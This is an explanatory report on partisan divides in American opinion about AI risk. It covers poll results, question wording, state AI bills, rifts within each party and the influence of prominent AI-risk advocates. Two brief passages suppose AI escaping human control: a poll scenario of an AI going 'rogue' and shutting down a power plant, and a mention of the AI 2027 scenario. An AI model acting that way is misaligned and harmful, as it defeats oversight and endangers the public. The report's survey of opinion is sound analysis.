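The Axios Harris Poll 100 rates well-known companies by reputation. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. Partisan gaps also grew for Nvidia, Meta and X, with Republicans again more favorable. Anthropic's gap was one point, in a year when the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The newspaper concluded that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. That seems too strong, since 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 44 percent of Republicans.

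In 2025, according to Pew, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. Tech Brew reports the reverse for the European Union, which 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted to do so.

Republicans and Democrats can share the worry that polls show and still differ in their trust and company ratings, because these depend on what people think of those in charge. A Republican may expect AI to do harm, want more rules and still trust a Republican administration to write them, while a Democrat with the same expectations may trust neither the administration nor the executives who work with it.

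The partisan gap on AI can be much wider when a survey question names politicians. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but Democrats and Republicans in the same survey differed by only 24 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, a question that named no politician. If the parties are the same size, party membership accounts for about 44 percent of the variance in answers to the Harris and Trump question and about 6 percent in answers to the question about government regulation.

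By September 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll taken with The Economist on 18–21 September, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A gap also opened over extinction, as liberals grew more concerned while conservatives' views barely changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

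In Annenberg's summer figures, 22 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a "very negative" effect on the country, which doesn't fit the idea that the parties agree about mild worry and differ only about strong worry. Either the gap widened quickly after July, or people answer differently when a pollster asks about risks instead of overall effects. The September polls also followed a burst of public warnings from AI company staff, so some of the liberals' concern may fade.

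Even the new gaps are small compared with the disagreement within each group. If the groups are equal in size, the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives accounts for about 3 percent of the variance in concern about extinction, and the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in calling the risks very serious. A Republican legislator who worries about AI still shares that worry with many Republican voters.

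The gap between the parties is about as large as it used to be, but its direction has reversed. In January 2019 GovAI, a research group, published a survey in which Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than Republicans, by a fifth of a standard deviation after allowing for age, sex, education and income. Democrats have since become the warier party.

### Four beliefs about AI and the economy

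Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, examined the beliefs behind general attitudes. In November 2023 they surveyed 6,056 people, split evenly between the United States and Canada. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT, then predicted how adopting such a tool would affect a company's profits, sales, product quality, prices, wages and number of workers, as well as inequality among people in the same occupation. They also said whether the tool would make workers better at their jobs or replace them.

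Borwein and colleagues then used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people who answer in similar ways. It assumes that everyone belongs to one of a few hidden types, and that these types explain why certain answers go together. If people who expect lower wages also tend to expect higher prices, for instance, the explanation would be that both answers are common within one type. The method estimates how common each type is, how its members answer and how likely each respondent is to belong to it. Researchers have to choose the number of types, and Borwein and colleagues chose four, partly because adding more improved the fit less and less.

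| Type | Share | What they expect from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substituters | 37.5% | It replaces workers' skills, cuts wages and hiring, raises prices and lowers quality; only companies gain |
| Complementers | 33.5% | It improves workers' skills and products, though prices rise and hiring falls |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | It makes little difference to anything |

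American Substituters and Skeptics were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020 and less likely to have voted for Biden. In Canada, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for the New Democrats, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. The belief that AI replaces workers was therefore associated with right-wing voting in the United States and left-wing voting in Canada, which suggests that the belief is not inherently partisan.

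Respondents also chose up to three of ten policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular overall. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to want to tax and regulate AI and to reduce immigration, while Complementers put more faith in education and retraining. An anti-immigration party could use the fear of AI as easily as a pro-regulation one. (Complementers were also keener on restricting trade, which is hard to square with the rest.)

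The study is a limited guide to opinion in 2026 because its respondents were volunteers from YouGov's panel, were recalling votes from 2020, and were not asked about extinction. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?*, by the same team (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024), described the party divide as "not yet entrenched", and it does seem to have reversed since. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm employment. Borwein and colleagues think the Trump administration's alliance with AI companies may have changed which party's voters are friendlier to AI. They still expect many Republican voters to keep seeing AI as a threat to jobs, but ask how long that can last while their party's leaders promote it.

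### Age, sex, education and income

On several questions, other divisions are wider than the partisan one. The table shows percentage-point gaps between Democrats and Republicans, the youngest and oldest adults, men and women, people with at least a four-year degree and those who stopped at high school, and households with incomes above $200,000 and below $35,000. The first two rows come from Eom and colleagues and the last two from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer wave.

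| Opinion | Party | Age | Sex | Education | Income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is risky for society | 2 | 13 | 6 | 0 | – |
| Industry should fund AI research | 4 | 13 | 15 | 21 | 22 |
| AI will be bad for the country | 5 | 17 | – | – | – |
| Government has regulated AI too little | 22 | 4 | – | – | – |

Party matters most on questions about government, while age and sex matter more on questions about the technology itself. Women see more risk than men. Education and income make a large difference to support for research, but in the Wisconsin survey, graduates and people who left school at 18 considered AI equally risky. Graduates may expect greater benefits in return.

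Young adults are the most pessimistic about AI, even though they use it more than older people do and people who use AI more are generally more optimistic about it. In Annenberg's survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. Adults under 30 use AI more than people over 65, but 47 percent of them expected a bad effect, compared with 30 percent of the older group. NBC News found the same age pattern in March. Net favorability (favorable minus unfavorable views) was −44 among men aged 18 to 34 and −41 among women of that age, but +2 among men over 50. In Borwein and colleagues' 2023 survey, younger people had been more likely to be Complementers, so many of them may have soured on AI since.

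Some apparent party differences reflect differences in education and occupation. *The Politics of AI* (2026) uses Gallup's surveys of workers, in which 30 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans reported using AI frequently at work in early 2026. Among people with the same level of education, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

When Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 separate concerns about AI, demographics together explained only 8 percent of the variation in overall concern. Being a woman and being spiritual each made a small difference, and political alignment made no significant difference.

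### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have asked about human extinction in quite different ways. YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,128 adults in August 2025 and another 1,770 for Yahoo News in October. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes the October poll. YouGov asked about extinction again around March 2026, and Quinnipiac did so in September. The questions below are paraphrased.

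| Poll | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Which things are most likely to cause human extinction? (Pick up to three) | Nuclear war 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26% |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, around March 2026 | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
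| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

Some of the rise from 41 to 73 percent may be a real change of opinion after September's warnings, but the wording must account for much of it. Quinnipiac's question set a low bar, because a system that "could potentially" threaten survival need not be likely to do so, and a threat to survival is not the same as human extinction. YouGov's March question was about technology in general, which may have brought fewer frightening images to mind.

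"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent could both reasonably be very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reworked an earlier YouGov poll, asking 2,444 American adults separately how likely extinction was within 10 years and within 50 years. Asking about likelihood avoids this ambiguity, but people differ over what counts as "somewhat likely". Asking for numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the public's estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament varied enormously with the question's format.

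News reports can make a poll result sound stronger than it is. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents "fear" a threat to human survival, though nearly half of those people were only somewhat concerned. News reports can also make one poll look like several. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covers a Politico poll from September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared two days earlier and may well describe the same poll. The Express Tribune puts the share who see at least a moderate risk at about two-thirds.

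People answer more consistently when pollsters ask what should be done. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. So the public's view is closer to that of the executives who called for a slowdown that month than to Yudkowsky's.

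### Why extinction ranks low

People can think extinction is possible and still worry more about ordinary harms from technology. In YouGov's March survey, 41 percent of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race, and only 14 percent were *very* concerned. By comparison, 84 percent were concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 79 percent about children's development.

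Annenberg asked respondents about 13 areas that AI might affect, but extinction was not one of them. They were most pessimistic about privacy, where 69 percent expected a negative effect, followed by children's safety online at 61 percent and jobs at 58 percent. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm.

Many people have some experience of the harms near the top of these lists, such as receiving a notice about stolen data or watching a child with a phone, but nobody has seen an AI take control of a country. People also tend to expect AI to harm others more than themselves. In the Wisconsin survey, 49 percent rated AI as highly risky for society, 35 percent for the average American and 24 percent for themselves. Few people seem to consider that extinction would include them when they answer.

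More people worry about humans using AI to cause a catastrophe than about AI causing one on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which was more worrying, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own, 52 percent chose people and 33 percent chose AI agents. Those who warn about loss of control are therefore asking the public to focus on the danger that most respondents found less worrying.

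SmarterArticles cites the Yahoo News poll, in which 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and suggests that people put the thought of extinction aside and get on with their work. But people may be using AI less. Between Annenberg's two waves, the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent, and the share using it almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent. This may have had nothing to do with fear, because the second wave took place during the summer holidays.

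Concern can become more important to voters without becoming more common. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, in a discussion published by the magazine The Argument, worried that this would take a crisis. The magazine's director of political data compared AI with abortion. Most voters had opposed overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but polls did not show how much overturning it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so. Polls may also not show how much voters would care about losing jobs to AI until it happens. Voters in The Argument's polling opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two that AI has already affected most.

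### Other countries, and people with more influence

Americans are more worried about AI than most other people. Tech Brew reports that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 34 percent across the countries Pew surveyed in 2025. In an April 2026 survey of 2,000 Britons by King's College London (2026), 48 percent said they would rather avoid technologies based on AI, 41 percent were afraid of AI, and only 24 percent thought it was good for humanity.

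For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed respondents pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which they preferred. The regulations varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Regulations that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either other feature. People preferred safety in every country, although in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

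Left-right ideology made no difference to these preferences. That fits the older American polls better than those of September 2026, but the study pools seven countries, and AI may not be a party issue in most of them.

Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than other respondents. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly expected AI to complement workers and favored long-term policies, while citizens were more likely to expect it to replace workers and wanted protection from short-term harm. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences such as education.

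AI researchers also seem calmer than the public, at least about the worst outcome. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put its chance at 5 percent, which few people would call likely, whereas 53 percent of the Yahoo News sample thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but an official who judges public feeling by talking to colleagues, professionals and technical advisers will probably underestimate how worried ordinary voters are.

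## How AI risk becomes a party issue

An issue can become partisan even if nobody learns anything new about it, because voters and officials often look to their own party for guidance on unfamiliar questions.

### How a new issue gets its sides

Suppose a state legislator has to vote on a bill about a technology that neither party has discussed. Few voters have a settled view either, so the legislator may judge the bill on its merits. That changes when something in the bill recalls an older dispute. A Republican who notices a new tax, or a Democrat who notices a threat to civil rights, already knows what their party thinks about such things. If enough legislators vote on that basis, the result shows where each party stands, and party leaders then repeat the position in speeches and interviews. Followers can use such signals, called elite cues, to take a side without studying the question.

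In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff identify four features of a proposal that can start this process, which they call partisan triggers:

- **The definition of the problem.** Software that nobody can inspect is a fairly new problem, while racial discrimination is an old one on which the parties disagree.
- **The policy tool.** Making a company notify its customers bothers fewer Republicans than giving a government agency new powers.
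- **The people who speak for it.** Legislators in both parties may listen to a professor, but a civil rights group or a business lobby tends to appeal to one side.
- **The existing policy area.** A bill about police software can inherit the parties' disagreements about policing.

AI touches so many policy areas that sponsors often have some choice about which one to place a bill in. Jacobson and colleagues call looking for the most favorable area "subsystem shopping".

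### State legislators before ChatGPT

In December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than a minor obstacle to innovation.

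The parties disagreed much more about policy tools. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8 percent wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

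Legislators ranked seven kinds of people and organizations by how important it was to listen to them about AI. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to international bodies. Academics may be an exception to the party divide, since legislators in both parties ranked them second on average on ethical and social questions.

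The gap between the parties also varied by policy area. Fifty-one percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed its benefits. For self-driving cars, which had no obvious place in older party disputes, the figures were 28 and 31 percent.

The response rate was only about 2 percent, and legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a difference between the parties on whether to regulate now would have had to be about 18 points to be statistically significant, so the survey can't show that they agreed on that question. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is large enough to take seriously. The answers are also nearly five years old, and many of the legislators had probably given AI little thought at the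 time.

### Idaho and Colorado

In 2019 Idaho's legislature considered a bill, sponsored by Republican Representative Chaney, on pretrial risk assessment, which uses software to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could introduce racial bias. One legislator denied that such bias existed, and a representative of the state's criminal defense attorneys said the existing bail system was a more serious source of unfairness.

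Chaney then emphasized transparency more, complaining that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor. Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free from bias, but kept one that opened the tools' documentation to the public, even where companies claimed trade secrets. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. The example interested some skeptics because it made the bill seem to be about government software in general rather than criminal justice. The bill passed unanimously.

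The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, also played a central part in drafting it. Bail insurers lose customers when courts release defendants without bail, so they had a reason to want restrictions on software that made release easier.

Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing, by contrast, passed on a party-line vote, although it only required insurers to test their AI systems and report on them, without enforcement. Its supporters wanted to stop insurers' use of AI from discriminating against protected groups. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations testified in favor. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for sweeping changes, and no academics testified. The bill's mild requirements were evidently not enough to prevent a partisan split when the problem, the witnesses and the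 policy area were all reminders of old disputes.

The two cases fit the theory, but they can't show which trigger matters most because several triggers changed at once. Idaho's bill also had a Republican sponsor in a Republican-dominated legislature, which may explain much of its success. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their sample leaves out any that died in a party fight and probably makes early AI policy look more bipartisan than it was.

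### Agreement about harms, disagreement about remedies

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected the same effects from AI. Overall, 83 percent of officials expected more surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation.

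Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about policy. The table shows the approximate gaps between them on a five-point scale, calculated from Hatz and colleagues' regression results, which adjust for age, sex, education and other differences.

| Question | Party gap |
| --- | --- |
| Universal basic income | 1.7 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | 1.3 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | 0.7 |
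| Rules to make AI safe, robust and fair | 0.6 |
| AI's effect on quality of life | 0.3 |
| Stricter data privacy rules | No significant difference |

The largest gaps were over income support and taxes, which the parties had argued about long before AI. Safety rules divided officials much less. Democrats were more favorable on every policy in the table that showed a significant gap.

Between the two surveys, support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. The gap halved to 16 points after ChatGPT had brought AI to wide public attention. However, each survey had a different sample, and the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant. About half of the officials said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, which gives them good reason to follow their party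 if it takes a position.

### The triggers applied to extinction warnings

Losing control of AI is a new political problem, and neither party has a long record on it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people who warn about extinction also need to propose remedies, and these are easier to place in older disputes than the problem itself. The table shows how each trigger might apply.

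| Trigger | Less likely to divide the parties | More likely to divide them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | People lose control of AI | AI worsens racial or economic inequality |
| Tool | Testing and incident reports | Licensing or international limits |
| Speaker | Academics | AI companies or party leaders |
| Policy area | Public safety | Competition with China |

Under a licensing system, companies would need a government agency's permission to train or release a powerful model. To many Republicans this looks like an ordinary expansion of government, whatever its purpose. International limits raise the question of how far Americans should trust foreign governments and bodies such as the United Nations, which Democratic legislators were more willing than Republicans to heed in the 2021 survey.

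Republicans usually give business a sympathetic hearing, but support from the largest AI companies may not win them over to AI regulation. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), Trump's accelerationist allies think the leading companies are raising alarms to obtain rules that favor them. This is an accusation of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. Democrats tend to trust companies less than Republicans do, so a chief executive who asks for regulation may meet suspicion from both parties.

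Concern about China can divide people who agree that AI is dangerous over what to do about it. Most respondents to Politico's September 2026 poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether reducing that risk was worth possibly falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. Anyone who makes AI a national security issue in the hope of winning Republican support may find that the usual conclusion in that field is to develop AI faster.

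Parties in other countries also differ over how to define the problem. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments and finds that the main party families gave the subject similar attention. Among speeches that took a clear view of AI's effects, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work. Conservative and radical-right parties mentioned opportunities in roughly 80 to 86 percent of such speeches and threats in about a third. The speeches concerned jobs rather than extinction, but they suggest that right-wing populists are not hostile to AI everywhere, even though some in the United States are.

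### What members of Congress have said

In January 2026 a blogger used language models to score the views of every member of Congress on AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements, and GPT-4o scored the statements for how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. The blogger then compared the scores with each member's position on a left-right scale.

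About 20 members of Congress seemed to take AGI seriously, and there was no party pattern among them. The published list includes ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. Most of the scores on existential risk looked like noise, but the majority of the most worried members were Democrats.

The blogger's comments on each member suggest that members of both parties had concluded AI would be extremely powerful but differed about the danger. The comments describe nine of the ten Democrats on the list as at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with at most four of the Republicans, including one doubtful case. Five of the other Republicans appeared to worry only about losing a race with China, and the natural response to that worry was to build the technology first.

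The method has serious weaknesses. The model found no substantial statements from 151 members, who may still have views, and what politicians do say in public is partly meant for their voters. The existential risk score was based on danger to humanity, not just to the United States, which may have lowered the scores of Republicans who talk about the same danger in national terms. The blogger checked only some of the scores and acknowledged that they were noisy. So few members scored at the worried end of the scale that a handful of errors could change the party balance there. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, made the list because of a 2023 podcast with Yudkowsky. The exercise also took place eight months before the warnings of September 2026, which led several politicians to speak about extinction for the first time or more bluntly than before.

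### Two kinds of Republican

Republicans with ties to the technology industry, such as Sacks and Andreessen, generally want AI companies to grow quickly with few restrictions. Populists and religious conservatives are more likely to see AI as a threat to workers, children and human dignity, and to distrust the people who own it. Their best-known figures include Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), citing Politico, describes Hawley's campaign against AI as a "populist push" that has exposed a division in the party.

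The two camps met in Dallas on 9 September 2026, when Joe Allen, a populist critic of AI, debated the technology investor Joe Lonsdale before a hard-right audience (Smith 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). Allen called data centers incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken out and invaded other companies. He was warning about loss of control in terms of immigration, the issue on which his audience already held the strongest views. This is a good example of subsystem shopping, since Allen deliberately tied AI to a divisive policy area. That may work well with Republicans, but it gives Democrats a new reason to dislike the argument.

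Trump sent the opposite cue that month by calling the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax. Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, cites polling in which 47 percent of Republicans opposed data centers, opposition that is hard to attribute to Democrats. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) reports that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers also said they took the risks seriously.

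### How voters judge the two camps

The Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative research group, tested both camps' messages on voters. For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (2026), Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Respondents read statements by five public figures in random order, without being told who had made them.

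| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster science and higher productivity will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

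Thirty-one percent of voters disagreed with Andreessen, almost as many as agreed with him. Only 18 percent disagreed with Altman's statement, so praise for AI is not always unpopular. The pope's appeal to moral discernment was easy to agree with, even for an accelerationist. None of the five statements mentioned extinction. The percentages cover voters as a whole, so they don't show whether Republicans preferred Hawley's message to Sacks's.

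Leaving out the speakers' names made this a fair test of the messages, but voters usually know who is speaking. A Democrat might agree with Hawley's sentence without his name attached, then reject it after learning that he said it.

Toscano and Stone also tested how positions on AI affect support for candidates. Each respondent considered either a Democratic or a Republican candidate who held one of three positions, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Supporting liability for AI companies that harm children helped candidates of both parties. Another position was support for preemption, a federal measure that stops states from making their own AI rules, which Republican leaders in Congress had twice tried and failed to pass. It made Republican-aligned voters less likely to vote for a Republican candidate in the 17 states where Trump did best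 in 2024, but more likely to do so in Democratic states.

The third position, faster permits for power plants that serve data centers, had at most a very small effect on Republicans. The institute's summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, is therefore broader than the evidence, which mostly concerns preemption. The institute had also campaigned against preemption before it ran the survey. Random assignment makes the comparisons fair, but people are poor judges of whether one policy would change their vote.

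Sixty-nine percent of voters wanted major financial penalties for a company if its AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, a scenario fairly close to the feared loss of control over AI. About as many wanted them if a company's chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Presenting loss of control as a liability issue may appeal to populist Republicans, because liability punishes a company after the fact and doesn't require a new licensing agency.

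### Divisions among Democrats

Democrats agree more on the need for AI regulation than on its form. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft bill that would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats, led by Ted Lieu and two colleagues, rejected the draft the same day. The ACLU also objected to overriding state laws, as did the main federation of American labor unions and an AI safety group. Lieu still said he agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent.

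Sanders went much further in June, proposing that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in major AI companies, with seats on their boards. Days later Trump told reporters that he would discuss government stakes with the companies, though he talked about sharing the money rather than controlling the technology. By September, Basu reports, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were proposing to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego preferred a bipartisan committee with the power to demand evidence.

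These divisions allow some unusual alliances. In September 2026 Sanders and Bannon both called for more oversight of AI, as Hale (2026) reports in *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*. Both distrust concentrated wealth, and each can reassure followers who would ignore the other. But people who agree that AI companies have too much power can still disagree about who should have it instead. Giving the federal government half the seats on every AI company's board, for example, might appeal far more to Sanders's supporters than to conservatives who dislike Washington as much as Silicon Valley.

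Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the November elections. Voters slightly favored Republicans on the issue in a New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), while Ortutay and Sanders found in October that few Americans thought either party handled AI better. Democrats were by then trying to make opposition to AI part of their appeal for the 2028 presidential election (Mills and Curi, 2026, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*). If they succeed, agreeing with them on AI will become politically riskier for Republican politicians.

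### The example of climate change

Climate change is the usual example of a scientific warning that became a party issue. Merkley and Stecula (2021) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republicans became more skeptical partly in reaction to Democratic leaders. They used nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 to measure how skepticism changed, and compared those changes with the political cues in news coverage.

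According to Big Think's account of the study, cues from Democrats in favor of climate science came before increases in Republican skepticism, while changes in opinion did not predict changes in the cues. This suggests that politicians were not simply responding to voters. The researchers also ran an experiment in which nearly 3,000 adults read about the scientific consensus along with a cue from a Democratic or Republican politician, and the results supported the same conclusion.

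Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news were more skeptical of climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. A general distrust of science would not explain why political news affected their views on only one of these subjects. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, likewise argues that Republicans heard plenty about the dangers of climate change, but mostly from politicians they opposed.

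By this account, a Democratic leader who warns about AI could make Republicans less worried, even if the warning is accurate. There is little sign of this so far. Conservatives were about as concerned about extinction from AI in September 2026 as in 2023, while liberals had grown more concerned. But the climate backlash took years to develop, so it is too early to expect a clear answer.

Republicans also hear about AI risk from people on their own side, including Hawley and Bannon, which may keep it from becoming a party issue, though perhaps not completely. Research cited in Big Think found a similar reaction among Democrats before the Iraq War, when their own leaders sent mixed messages.

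People who campaign on AI risk disagree about how much partisan association hurts their cause. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that the movement should take only the political positions its central aims require. Each extra opinion, such as one on immigration or the Middle East, makes it less credible to people who disagree, and the post cites climate change as a warning. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) replies that support from one party doesn't damage a cause that is already popular. When Sanders opposed a brand of surveillance camera, many right-wing social media users said they disliked him but agreed. Trump also gave way on tariffs under heavy partisan criticism, because the policy was unpopular.

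These examples show that politicians can retreat from an unpopular policy when their opponents attack it, and that some voters can agree with a politician they dislike. They don't show how years of such cues affect a party's average opinion, which is what the climate research measured. But the two arguments address different goals. A campaign that needs a decision from Trump within two years may gain from loud support on the left, even if that support makes Republicans harder to persuade ten years from now. For the same reason, garrison also wants more money for right-wing groups that worry about AI.

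## Who holds influence among those who warn

Almost none of the people who warn about AI can pass or block a law, so their influence depends on whether government officials listen to them. Officials listen to different people for different reasons.

| Source of influence | Some people who have it | What it lets them do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific standing | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Address governments and international bodies as experts |
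| Authorship of the ideas | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares | Supply the arguments that others repeat |
| Control of a company | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman | Delay a model or release it |
| Organizations and campaigns | Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute), Andrea Miotti (ControlAI) | Collect signatures, promote bills and pay for publicity |
| Inside knowledge | Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon, Joe Benton | Describe what companies do out of public view |
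| Money | Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn | Decide which organizations can afford to exist |

Bengio's scientific standing has probably given him more access to policymakers than anyone else has gained this way. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, which Fortune (2023) ranks among the highest honors in computer science, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In July 2025 Bengio announced that he had co-written the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, and a month later he discussed AI risk with Canada's prime minister. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

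Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable honors, but many people who worry about extinction learned the argument from them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how John Sherman, a Baltimore video producer who knew nothing about AI, came across a Time article by Yudkowsky in 2023. Sherman now runs a nonprofit that warns about extinction. But writers can't control what readers do with their ideas. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* spread similar worries and also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

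Amodei and Altman are the only people in the table who can act directly on their own warnings. No outside scientist could have ordered OpenAI to pause parts of its frontier development in 2026, for example. Both men also get some of the same invitations as the scientists. They addressed the Security Council alongside Bengio, who thought their speeches were very similar to his.

People who leave AI companies can say what happens inside them. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might escape control. Vice President JD Vance read it. Their inside knowledge goes out of date quickly, since someone who left in 2024 has never seen the models that companies trained in 2026.

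### How much the top few have

There is no single measure of influence, and the partial ones mostly cover AI experts in general.

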